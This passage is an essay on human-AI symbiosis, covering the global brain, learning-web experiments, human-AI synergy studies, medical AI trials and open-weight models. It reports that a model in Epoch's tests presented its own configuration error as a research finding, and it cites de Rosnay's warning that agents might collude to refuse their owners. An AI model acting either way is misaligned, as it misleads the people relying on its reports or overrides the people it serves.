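Licklider mostly asked which tasks a person should hand over to a machine. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, asked in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) how the person's whole way of working would change. He used "augmenting" to mean improving someone's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He treated people and their language, tools, methods and training as one system, in which a change to any part could alter the others.

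Engelbart illustrated this with an imaginary writing machine. A writer passes a pen-like reader over a line in an old draft, and the machine types it out again. Because text is now easy to reuse and rearrange, the writer can put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later. That makes longer and more complicated arguments manageable, so the writer begins to try thinking them through.

He also described an architect who designs a house on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside and the foundations, and works out that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect stores the design with the reasoning behind it, so that builders, clients and other architects can explore it and add notes.

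Engelbart proposed to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to speed up the rest of the research, so he wanted to start by helping computer programmers, who could use better tools to build better tools. This resembles the argument that AI will accelerate AI research, except that here people also become more capable at each step. The danger is also similar, because if only one company or army had the tools, its members could improve faster than everyone else, and nothing in Engelbart's plan for individual augmentation would stop them from using that lead.

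### From partners to a planetary organism

The French scientist Joël de Rosnay extended symbiosis to the whole planet. His book on "symbiotic man" was a bestseller in France in 1995, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Symbiotic Man*. In it he predicts a living "cybiont" made up of humanity, its technology and the environment. In an interview with Casalegno (1998), *Une vision du futur*, he compared people to the cells of this organism or the neurons of the earth. He expected the person of the future to be an ordinary human being in close partnership with the systems people had built around themselves, not a superman or a robot. He said people were building the cybiont without any overall plan, much as enzymes work inside a cell.

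De Rosnay called the cybiont a hypothetical model for imagining a possible future and working back to today's choices. He also described software agents that would sort their owner's messages, arrange meetings with other people's agents and compare prices in hundreds of catalogues, much as AI agents do now. But he warned that because an agent would know its owner's habits and secrets, somebody could capture it and use it against the owner. He also warned that agents might band together to refuse their owners' demands.

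The comparison of society to a body has often served rulers. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cybernetics researcher, recounts that the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa told rebellious commoners that the whole body would die if the hands rose up against the other organs. Heylighen argues that this use of the comparison rests on outdated biology. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) points out that biologists now explain most of what organisms do through many parts adjusting to one another, without a central planner. Heylighen expects a more organism-like society to have more freedom and variety.

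### The learning web

Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen tried to turn the global brain from a comparison into a working mechanism. They began with Hebb's rule, the principle that brain cells which are active together become more strongly connected. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, applied it to web pages. Their software gives every possible link a strength and updates it as people read:

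- **Frequency:** when a reader goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity:** if the reader continues from B to page C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- **Symmetry:** the move from A to B also adds 0.3 to the link from B back to A.

Each page displays only its strongest links. The software stores the others, but readers seldom see them. It uses transitivity and symmetry to propose new links, and readers' clicks determine whether those links grow stronger or disappear from the page.

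Suppose a site has three pages, on bread, yeast and beer. Bread links to Yeast, Yeast links to Beer, and ten readers follow those links in that order. All the strengths start at zero.

| Link | After one reader | After ten readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bread → Yeast | 1 | 10 |
| Yeast → Beer | 1 | 10 |
| Bread → Beer | 0.5 | 5 |
| Yeast → Bread | 0.3 | 3 |
| Beer → Yeast | 0.3 | 3 |
| Beer → Bread | 0 | 0 |

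If the site displays any new link that reaches a strength of 4, a shortcut from Bread to Beer appears after the eighth reader's visit, without any author adding it. If ten more people then use only the shortcut, its strength rises to 15 and it overtakes the link to Yeast. If people ignore it and the page has room for only a few links, more popular ones can replace it.

In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) describe how a search could use these strengths. In a method called spreading activation, the software gives a score to each page where the search starts, then passes that score along the page's links, with more going through the stronger ones. Suppose that, after the first ten readers, a search starts from Bread and Yeast, each with a score of 1. Bread passes 10/15 of its score to Yeast and 5/15 to Beer. Yeast passes 10/13 to Beer and 3/13 to Bread. Beer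 receives 5/15 + 10/13, or about 1.10, which is more than either of the others, so the software recommends the page on beer even though the user never typed the word.

Spreading activation was meant to help people whose questions were too vague for a search engine that only matched words. Heylighen and Bollen imagined a dog owner who wonders why the dog keeps licking a mirror. Activation could spread from "dog" to "animal" and from "mirror" to "glass", leading the owner to an article about animals that like touching glass.

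### What the experiments found

Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on a network of 150 common English nouns with random links between them. Online volunteers saw one word and a list of ten others, chose the one they most associated with it, and moved on to that word's list. At first, "mind" was linked to words such as "table", "order" and "party". After people had made 600 choices across the network, the top three links from "mind" were "thought", "idea" and "research". By the end, the software had sorted many of the words into sensible groups, one of which contained "century", "day" and "evening".

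*Finding words through spreading activation* (Bollen, 1998) describes searches of the trained network. When a search started from "paper" and "education", most of the activation collected at "book". A search from "control" and "society" led to "government".

Popular words also attracted more and more visitors. In the first experiment, which used only frequency and transitivity, almost every path ended in the same group of closely related words, and words outside it had little chance to gain good links. Adding symmetry in the second experiment created ways out of the group and reduced the problem. Volunteers also tended to choose words near the top of a list, and only about a quarter asked to see more than the first ten, so a link could become stronger partly because it was already strong.

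*A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* estimates from server records that about 600 people took part in each experiment. The two final networks had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because the experiments used different volunteers and different random starting links, this suggests that the networks had captured some associations that people share. In a later simulation, a program with a known set of associations trained twenty networks, which matched those associations with an average correlation of 0.82. The rules can therefore copy a fixed pattern quite well, but a program follows its pattern more consistently than people do. Neither paper measured whether the new links helped anyone find information faster.

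One program on one server ran each experiment. The volunteers' choices shaped the content, but ownership and computing were fully centralized. To extend the method across the web, thousands of independent servers would need a common way to exchange information about their readers.

Heylighen acknowledged this difficulty in 2000, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*. He suggested that a huge central database, like those of Google and other companies, could track all the links instead. He thought this fitted badly with the idea of a global brain and would probably be only a short-term solution. More than 25 years later, private databases still do this. Google's ranking system, which learned from many months of people's searches and clicks, is close to a learning web, but a company owns it.

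### The Borg and the need for diversity

Heylighen argues that a collective like the Borg from *Star Trek*, which people often think of when they hear about a global brain, would be stupid. Different people notice different things and try different solutions, so a network in which everyone made the same choices would be no cleverer than one person. Even ants need some variety, because if they all followed existing trails, the colony would starve once the food there ran out.

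Heylighen bases this on the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby put forward in the 1950s. Imagine a repairer who faces 12 different faults but knows only three repairs. If any one repair has a different result for each fault, the repairer cannot reduce the number of different results below 12/3, or four. At most one of those can be the desired result, so some machines will stay broken. In general:

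number of different results ≥ number of different problems / number of different responses

To get the same good result every time, a repairer needs as many responses as there are faults. Heylighen concludes that the global brain should encourage people to develop freely, because that gives the global brain the widest range of responses.

The law is a good reason to want diversity, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will preserve any. A system can lose its variety, and it will then handle new problems badly. The word experiments tended to lose variety until the researchers added another rule, and people who take ideas from the same AI can produce more similar work. A ruler might prefer obedience to intelligence. Heylighen argues that the Soviet economy failed partly because its planners ignored feedback from the people it was supposed to serve, but the Soviet Union still lasted almost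 seventy years.

The law also doesn't require the variety to come from people. A company with thousands of different AI agents might have all the responses it needs while ignoring most of humanity.

Critics also worry that a web which rewards popular links would silence minorities. The Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ answers that the software only adds links to those the author has chosen, and that each page learns from its own readers. Even small groups, such as Trotskyites or specialists in quantum gravity, would therefore find links that suited them. This seems right for a page that only specialists visit, but it is less reassuring for a page on a general subject, where a minority's links may never rank high enough for most people to see them.

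### Big Brother and anonymous data

A network that learns from what people read might also be used to spy on them. Heylighen answers that the learning web needs only a count of how many people went from one page to another, not a record of who they were. To get personal recommendations, users could keep a profile of their interests on their own computers, where nobody else could see it.

This is technically possible and would prevent a good deal of surveillance, but only if the operator chooses it or the law requires it. Heylighen admitted in 2000 that there was no standard for anonymizing such data and that many firms were collecting information about individuals. Firms have strong reasons to continue, because detailed profiles help them sell advertising.

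Removing names may not be enough either. Transitivity already requires the software to record that the same reader visited three pages in a row, and longer records can reveal who the reader is. In 2006 the internet company AOL published searches by about 650,000 customers, with numbers in place of names. Reporters from *The New York Times* soon identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Conversations with an AI assistant can reveal even more, since people describe their illnesses, work and families in full sentences.

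Perfect anonymity would protect readers from being watched and singled out, but it would give them no say over what the learning web shows everyone. Its operator could still steer people by secretly adding 1,000 to the weight of every link that led to a favoured politician, without knowing anything about any reader.

### Freedom, markets and staying outside

Heylighen compares the global brain's rules to traffic laws. Drivers give up the choice of which side of the road to use, and in return they can travel safely almost anywhere. The intelligent web would only give advice, which users could ignore. Its overall behaviour would depend on what they wanted, just as a market responds to what customers buy. It would cease to exist if everyone stopped using it.

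Markets let millions of people influence an outcome without a planner, as Hayek argued. But customers with more money have more influence, and one seller can come to dominate. A customer's threat to leave is also weak unless many others leave too. Heylighen expects countries and groups that join the global brain to gain such an advantage that the rest will have to follow or be "left behind". He would tolerate hermits and small communities that stayed outside, provided they did no harm, but he thinks few people would give up the benefits. By his account, then, individuals who refused to take part would be at a serious disadvantage.

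He also thinks rival global brains are unlikely to last. During the Cold War, he argues, small differences in the speed of technical progress grew until the less successful bloc had to open up to the other. This resembles the argument that a modest lead in AI could become permanent. A single global brain would not be a singleton if it really had no authority at the top, but it could still make a mistake, and no independent system would be left to detect it.

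Heylighen does not rule out every kind of authority either. In the FAQ he proposes an international body, representing all users, that could change the network's standards when something went wrong. In *The Global Superorganism* he accepts that markets need governments to deal with problems such as pollution and speculation. He writes that centralising some control can be useful because people can see a separate government and replace it if it works badly. A cell benefits in a similar way from keeping its instructions together in its DNA, where small changes can produce new forms that are then subject to natural selection.

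This proposal is more convincing than one for a network that nobody controls. But like any government, it needs fair representation and a way to remove people who abuse their position, and the learning rules don't provide either.

### The largest nodes

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a different problem on a lecture slide titled *Large Machines in the Global Brain*. He wrote that as the network grows, its largest nodes "must be machines rather than humans", and their size will give them a strong influence over its values. He added that this rightly frightens many people, given how long ordinary people have struggled for a say in what their societies value.

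A person can read and talk for only so many hours a day, while an AI assistant can hold millions of conversations at once, and its developer can add more computers. If most people asked a few dozen large AI systems before they asked each other, those systems and their owners would have most of the influence, even in a network of eight billion people. An aggregator poses the same danger if it gives everyone an answer based on the beliefs of a few.

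Heylighen assumed that the network's values would come from its users, because machines only passed on and organised what people knew. Hibbard's objection was probably easier to dismiss when the biggest machines were search engines that pointed to pages people had written. A language model writes the answer itself, and its developer has trained it to treat some answers as better than others.

In *The Global Artificial Intelligence Is Here* (2015), Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT, also sees the danger as lying in who controls the system. He argues that phones, satellites and credit cards already act as the senses of a primitive global intelligence. He wants a large and varied group of people to guide it, and observes that organisations that use more digital tools tend to spread leadership more widely. He gives no figures for this, and the growth of large retail chains suggests it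 isn't a general rule. Pentland also thinks AI systems may have to replace most of today's bureaucracies. That could make government more accurate, but it would also remove many of the officials who might refuse an illegal order.

### Co-evolution as a feedback loop

More recent theorists write less about a planetary mind and more about the loop between people and the software that advises them. The Italian computer scientist Dino Pedreschi and colleagues describe this loop in *Human-AI Coevolution*. A company records people's choices and uses them to train an AI system. The system's recommendations then influence people's next choices, which become new training data. The learning web has the same structure, but today's loops are faster and include far more people.

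Navigation apps are a simple example. An app learns from its users' journeys which road is quickest and sends drivers there. If it sends too many, the road fills up and the app has to change its advice. Drivers who each received sensible directions can together cause a traffic jam on a street that used to be quiet. Pedreschi and colleagues want researchers to study these effects on whole cities and societies, because tests of a single user or algorithm will miss them.

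Co-evolution does not have to benefit both sides. Biologists also use the word for parasites and hosts that adapt to each other over many generations. An app that learns how to keep people scrolling is likewise co-evolving with users who learn to check it every few minutes. The company can measure millions of users and retrain its model on purpose, while each user adapts alone and often without noticing. Making the relationship more equal would require giving outsiders enough access to the company's data to see how the app affects people.

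### AI as part of the self

Some philosophers think a tool can become part of a person's mind. In a 1998 paper, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Otto always has the notebook with him, can use it easily and trusts it automatically, it functions as his memory and should count as part of his mind.

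An AI assistant on a phone can meet the same conditions, and Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI. On Clark's view, it makes little sense to ask whether people or machines will be in charge, because the thinker is already a combination of the two. People would still have to learn when to trust an assistant's answers, just as they learn when to doubt their own memories.

Otto's notebook, however, contains what Otto wrote, and nobody else can change it overnight. The company behind an assistant can retrain the model, rewrite its system prompt or close the account. If the assistant is part of the user's mind, the case for controlling the company is stronger, because tampering with the assistant would be closer to tampering with the person. A model that ran on the user's device and changed only with the user's permission would be more like the notebook.

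### Joining brains to computers

Heylighen and Bollen expected the link to become physical. In 1996 they imagined an implant that would pick up a thought, send it through the web and return it to the brain with more information attached. The dog owner would only have to wonder about the mirror, and an explanation would come to mind. Users' brains would become nodes that other people, or the web itself, could consult. Heylighen and Bollen suggested that people might have to contribute knowledge in exchange for using the system, and they left open whether anyone would agree to join "a system they only partially control".

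Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain implants, has promoted such links as a way for people to keep up with AI. He argues that typing and speaking are far too slow for exchanging information with computers, and that a faster connection would let people work closely with AI. Altman made a similar case for merging with machines in a 2017 essay. He also co-founded Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with OpenAI among its investors. The company hopes to communicate with brain cells through ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of electrodes.

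Brain implants already have medical benefits. Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, received an implant in January 2024 and used it to move a cursor and play chess by thinking. But the implant restored an ability that most people have, which is much easier than giving a healthy person the speed of an AI.

The brain itself may limit how quickly people can communicate with machines. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If they are right, a faster connection would carry little more information out of the brain than speech already does. An implant might still help by responding to intentions sooner,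 or by picking up brain activity that people can't put into words, but nobody has shown that this would let people supervise an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than they do.

A link that can write to the brain as well as read from it would also give its maker a more direct way to influence people than any app. And patients can't easily switch suppliers. The American company Second Sight made artificial retinas that restored some vision by stimulating nerve cells in the eye, and more than 350 people received them. When the company ran into financial trouble around 2020, it stopped supporting the device, and patients whose implants failed had nobody to repair them.

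## What happens when people and machines work together

Most partnerships between people and AI work through a screen rather than an implant. The person reads a program's suggestion and decides what to do with it. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on such pairs, and whether the results look good depends on what the pair is compared with. *Augmentation* means the person does better with the machine than alone. *Synergy* means the pair does better than both the person alone and the machine alone, which is what Licklider hoped symbiosis would achieve.

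### How a pair can do worse than the machine alone

Suppose, using invented scores, that a person and an AI each judge whether 100 insurance claims are honest. The person gets 70 right and the AI gets 90. Both are right about 65 claims, only the AI is right about 25, only the person is right about 5, and both are wrong about 5. The person sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision, so the result depends on the 30 claims where they disagree. If the person accepts 15 of the AI's 25 correct answers and keeps 3 of their own 5, the pair gets 65 + 15 + 3 = 83 right. This is augmentation, because the pair does better than the person alone, but it isn't synergy, because the pair does worse than the AI alone.

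Someone who always knew which answer to trust would score 95. A person who kept all five of their own correct answers would still have to accept more than 20 of the AI's 25 correct answers to beat the AI. If the AI had also been right about those five, nobody could have beaten it by choosing between the two answers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and AI can lack independent information in this way when both rely on the same literature and data.

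*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people and an AI working together did worse than the AI alone on one task but better than either alone on another, with the same set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at noticing when it is wrong.

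### What hundreds of experiments found

The 2024 paper combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), but used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers.

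| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955 |
| Comparisons that included AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Pair against person alone (*g*) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two (*g*) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average pair does better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. So AI usually helps people, but on average the better partner, whether human or AI, would have done better alone than the pair did. The margins of error overlap and the two analyses cover different kinds of AI, so the larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that partnerships are getting worse. But there is no sign that more capable AI has produced synergy.

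Results differed widely between tasks. In the 2024 analysis, pairs lost most when they chose between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but the 34 comparisons of such work were too few to rule out zero gain. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a bigger difference. Pairs did better than either alone when people beat the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI beat people (−0.54).

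The way people and AI share the work may explain some of the losses. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its advice and a person then made the whole decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. By 2026 there were enough such experiments to show that pairs who divided the work did better on both augmentation and synergy. This is only a correlation, and experimenters may divide the work mainly in tasks that suit it. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit when the AI explained its advice, while the later analysis found more augmentation.

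Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated review, so some errors probably survived. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested were out of date by the time the results appeared. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) adds that comparing average scores cannot explain why synergy arises. It proposes measuring how well each person works with AI, since some people should be better at it than others.

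### Doctors working with AI

The best trials of people and machines working together are in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every woman's X-rays. In the other group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read them, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

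Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that doctors found between screenings were 12 per cent less common, although that difference could be due to chance. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to a review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

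This is strong evidence of augmentation, especially since the AI often worked with only one radiologist, while the comparison group had two. The trial did not test for synergy, because the AI did not read any group's X-rays by itself. It also did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

AI has also helped doctors with colonoscopy, in which they look for growths in the bowel with a camera. The software analyses the video and marks anything suspicious. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, found that doctors detected at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 59.1 per cent of examinations with AI and 46.6 per cent without. The software cannot do this job alone, because somebody has to steer the camera.

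Diagnosing a patient from a written case is different, because a language model can do the whole task. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, doctors without it scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 92. The two-point gain could easily be due to chance. The doctors made little use of a model that diagnosed better than they did, perhaps because they did not trust it or did not know how to question it. Trusting it more would also be risky. Sánchez cites another trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI.

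### From chess teams to the Riemann hypothesis

Chess players were among the first to work with machines that could beat them. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in Spain in a match where both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

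In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, beating grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that working well with the computers had mattered more than skill at chess. That fits the later finding that human-machine pairs do better when they divide the work.

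The advantage did not last, because as chess programs improved, a person who overruled one became more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly all top games now end in draws. This makes it hard to show that the people contribute anything, though it doesn't prove that they contribute nothing, since two perfect players might also draw every game.

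AI systems already do some tasks without a human partner. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which an AI system checked photographs of their eyes for damage without a specialist reviewing its decisions. It found 87 per cent of the cases of eye disease and cleared 91 per cent of the patients without it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, suggests that people's share of the work is shrinking even in research, where they seemed likely to be needed for longer. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation where they might work together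 again. He says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline in the announcement runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports recompiling all 175,187 files and running a second, independently written checker without finding an error. Rubinstein used Claude to run these checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs, so the result doesn't depend on Claude judging its own work correctly.

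People knew that the hypothesis was true before anyone could fully explain why. Alpöge announced the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI tools. The 22 November version still relies on thirteen statements that are proved in the Lean files but not in the guide.

The proof is not a test of synergy, because nobody gave Claude the same problem without Alpöge. His choice of direction may have been essential, or Claude might have found another route. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has some reason to praise it, though mathematicians seldom give away credit for a result they have wanted since childhood. By his account, he contributed most at the start, by choosing what to try.

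### Work that AI cannot yet do alone

The leading models still fall short at far more ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results on the points they would expect a colleague to get right. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand over the task. In October the best two models averaged 65 per cent.

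The mistakes were often errors of judgement. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one. Hong and colleagues point out that work like this can be useful, but someone still has to find and fix every mistake.

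*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, which included newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. In research work they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poorly suited to replace the people who check their work.

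It makes sense that a model could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but be unable to plan a small study. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, both during the model's training and while it works, but no program can reliably determine whether a chart is clear or a finding matters. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls this uneven ability "jagged" and argues that the gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come mainly from simple errors or invented facts.

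Epoch is one small organisation, and its staff were judging machines that might one day replace them. But they did drop a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and they now partly automate that step in their own work.

### How people change

Co-evolution requires people to change too, and professional Go players are the clearest example of people improving. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than earlier novelties.

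Some of this improvement may be memorisation. Another study of professional games found the largest gains early in the game, where players can learn sequences from a program by heart. But Go players still have a reason to learn, because they practise with programs and compete in tournaments that ban them. In the model of knowledge collapse, people study less because AI's advice removes that reason.

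People may also pick up habits from AI without meaning to. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in speech after its release. Some academics were probably reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, but that is a weaker explanation for the change in unscripted podcasts. These words do little harm in themselves, and their spread doesn't show that people have also adopted opinions from ChatGPT. But developers train new models on transcripts of talks and podcasts, so the models can learn these habits back from people.

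The most worrying evidence concerns doctors who lose a skill after relying on AI. In a Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without it afterwards. The study compared 795 earlier examinations with 648 later ones, so another change between the two periods, such as in the doctors' workload, could explain part of the fall.

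A Norwegian trial designed to look for the same effect did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
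|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain after AI was removed, but this retained gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. The experienced doctors' performance did not change when AI was introduced or removed. This contradicts the Danish trial, in which experts clearly benefited and less experienced doctors did not, so it is still unclear whom the software helps most.

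The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28 to about 23 per cent. Most of the doctors also did only about 100 to 300 examinations with AI, and years of daily use could have a larger effect. Training may also matter. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

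### A stage in each task

For any one task, the partnership seems to be temporary. At first the machine is too weak to help. Then it helps a person who is still better at the task and can catch its errors, as with the bird photographs. Once the machine is clearly better, the person's corrections start to make the results worse, as they did with the hotel reviews. Chess went through all these stages in a few decades, and Epoch's simple charts may already be near the last one.

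People could stay involved in work as a whole for much longer, because a job contains many tasks and machines master them at different times. When AI takes over one task, people can spend more time on the others or find new ones. Even a superhuman machine can have weaknesses that people can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with a trick that most good players would have spotted. But another computer program had found the trick, so his wins are better evidence for using several different machines than for human superiority.

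The best way to tell how long the partnership will last would be to repeat the same tests of synergy with each new generation of AI, but few researchers collect the necessary data. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis, about 9 per cent, included the AI working alone, and the mammography trial did not include it either. Epoch's tests measure how far the AI gets by itself, but not how much better an employee would do with its help.

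People may also want to keep a person in charge of a decision even if a machine would decide better. A court might require a human judge because defendants can hold a person accountable, or a hospital might want a doctor who can refuse an order from its owners. Unlike the partnership Licklider expected to be temporary, this arrangement does not depend on people being better at the work. But it does require people who can still tell when the machine is wrong. If doctors lose that ability after years of relying on AI, requiring them to sign off on a diagnosis will do little to protect patients.

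## How AI can be spread across many owners and machines

A doctor who works with AI every day usually depends on a model that a company owns and can change overnight. Engineers can reduce this dependence by publishing models, running them on people's own devices, or training them on machines with many different owners. Each technique lessens some of the four kinds of concentration (ownership, computing, decisions and content) but has little effect on the others.

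### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. A hospital that downloads them can run the model on its own servers, write its own system prompt and keep the same version for years, even if the developer goes bankrupt. This spreads both computing and decisions about how people use the model.

The hospital can also retrain the model, for far less than it would cost to build one. In early 2025 Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors, and published the result. But Perplexity had to know which topics to look for. Anyone who downloads a model also gets any slant that nobody has noticed yet, so publishing weights does little by itself to vary content. People can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)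 points out.

Most developers of open models publish the weights but not everything needed to rebuild the model. *The state of open source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, examined sixteen notable open releases. None included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Users can alter such a model, but they can't rebuild it or check what it learned from. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a model on public supercomputers and released the data and code as well as the weights.

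### How far behind they are, and who trains them

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open and closed models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows daily until the next open release, and Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

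Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for early 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills for October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the secret ones are probably the better guide. All these comparisons leave out models the leading companies have built but not released.

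Chinese companies train most of the leading open-weight models. OpenRouter is a service that passes software developers' requests to many models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. An American hospital that adopts one of these Chinese models depends less on OpenAI or Anthropic, but its base model comes from a company that must obey Chinese censors.

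Many users of open-weight models don't run them on their own machines. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27 per cent named the cost of infrastructure or computing as an obstacle, and 23 per cent the difficulty of deploying and hosting a model. Someone who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company depends on that company, but can move to another host and keep the same model, whereas a ChatGPT customer who leaves OpenAI has to switch to a different one.

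### Models on the user's own device

A small enough model can run on a phone or laptop. A model with 8 billion weights stored at four bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a recent phone. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights and would need about 550 gigabytes at the same precision, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

Conversations with a local model can stay on the device, and the model works without a connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal. Local models are less capable than the best models, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that those able to run on a consumer graphics card were only a year or less behind.

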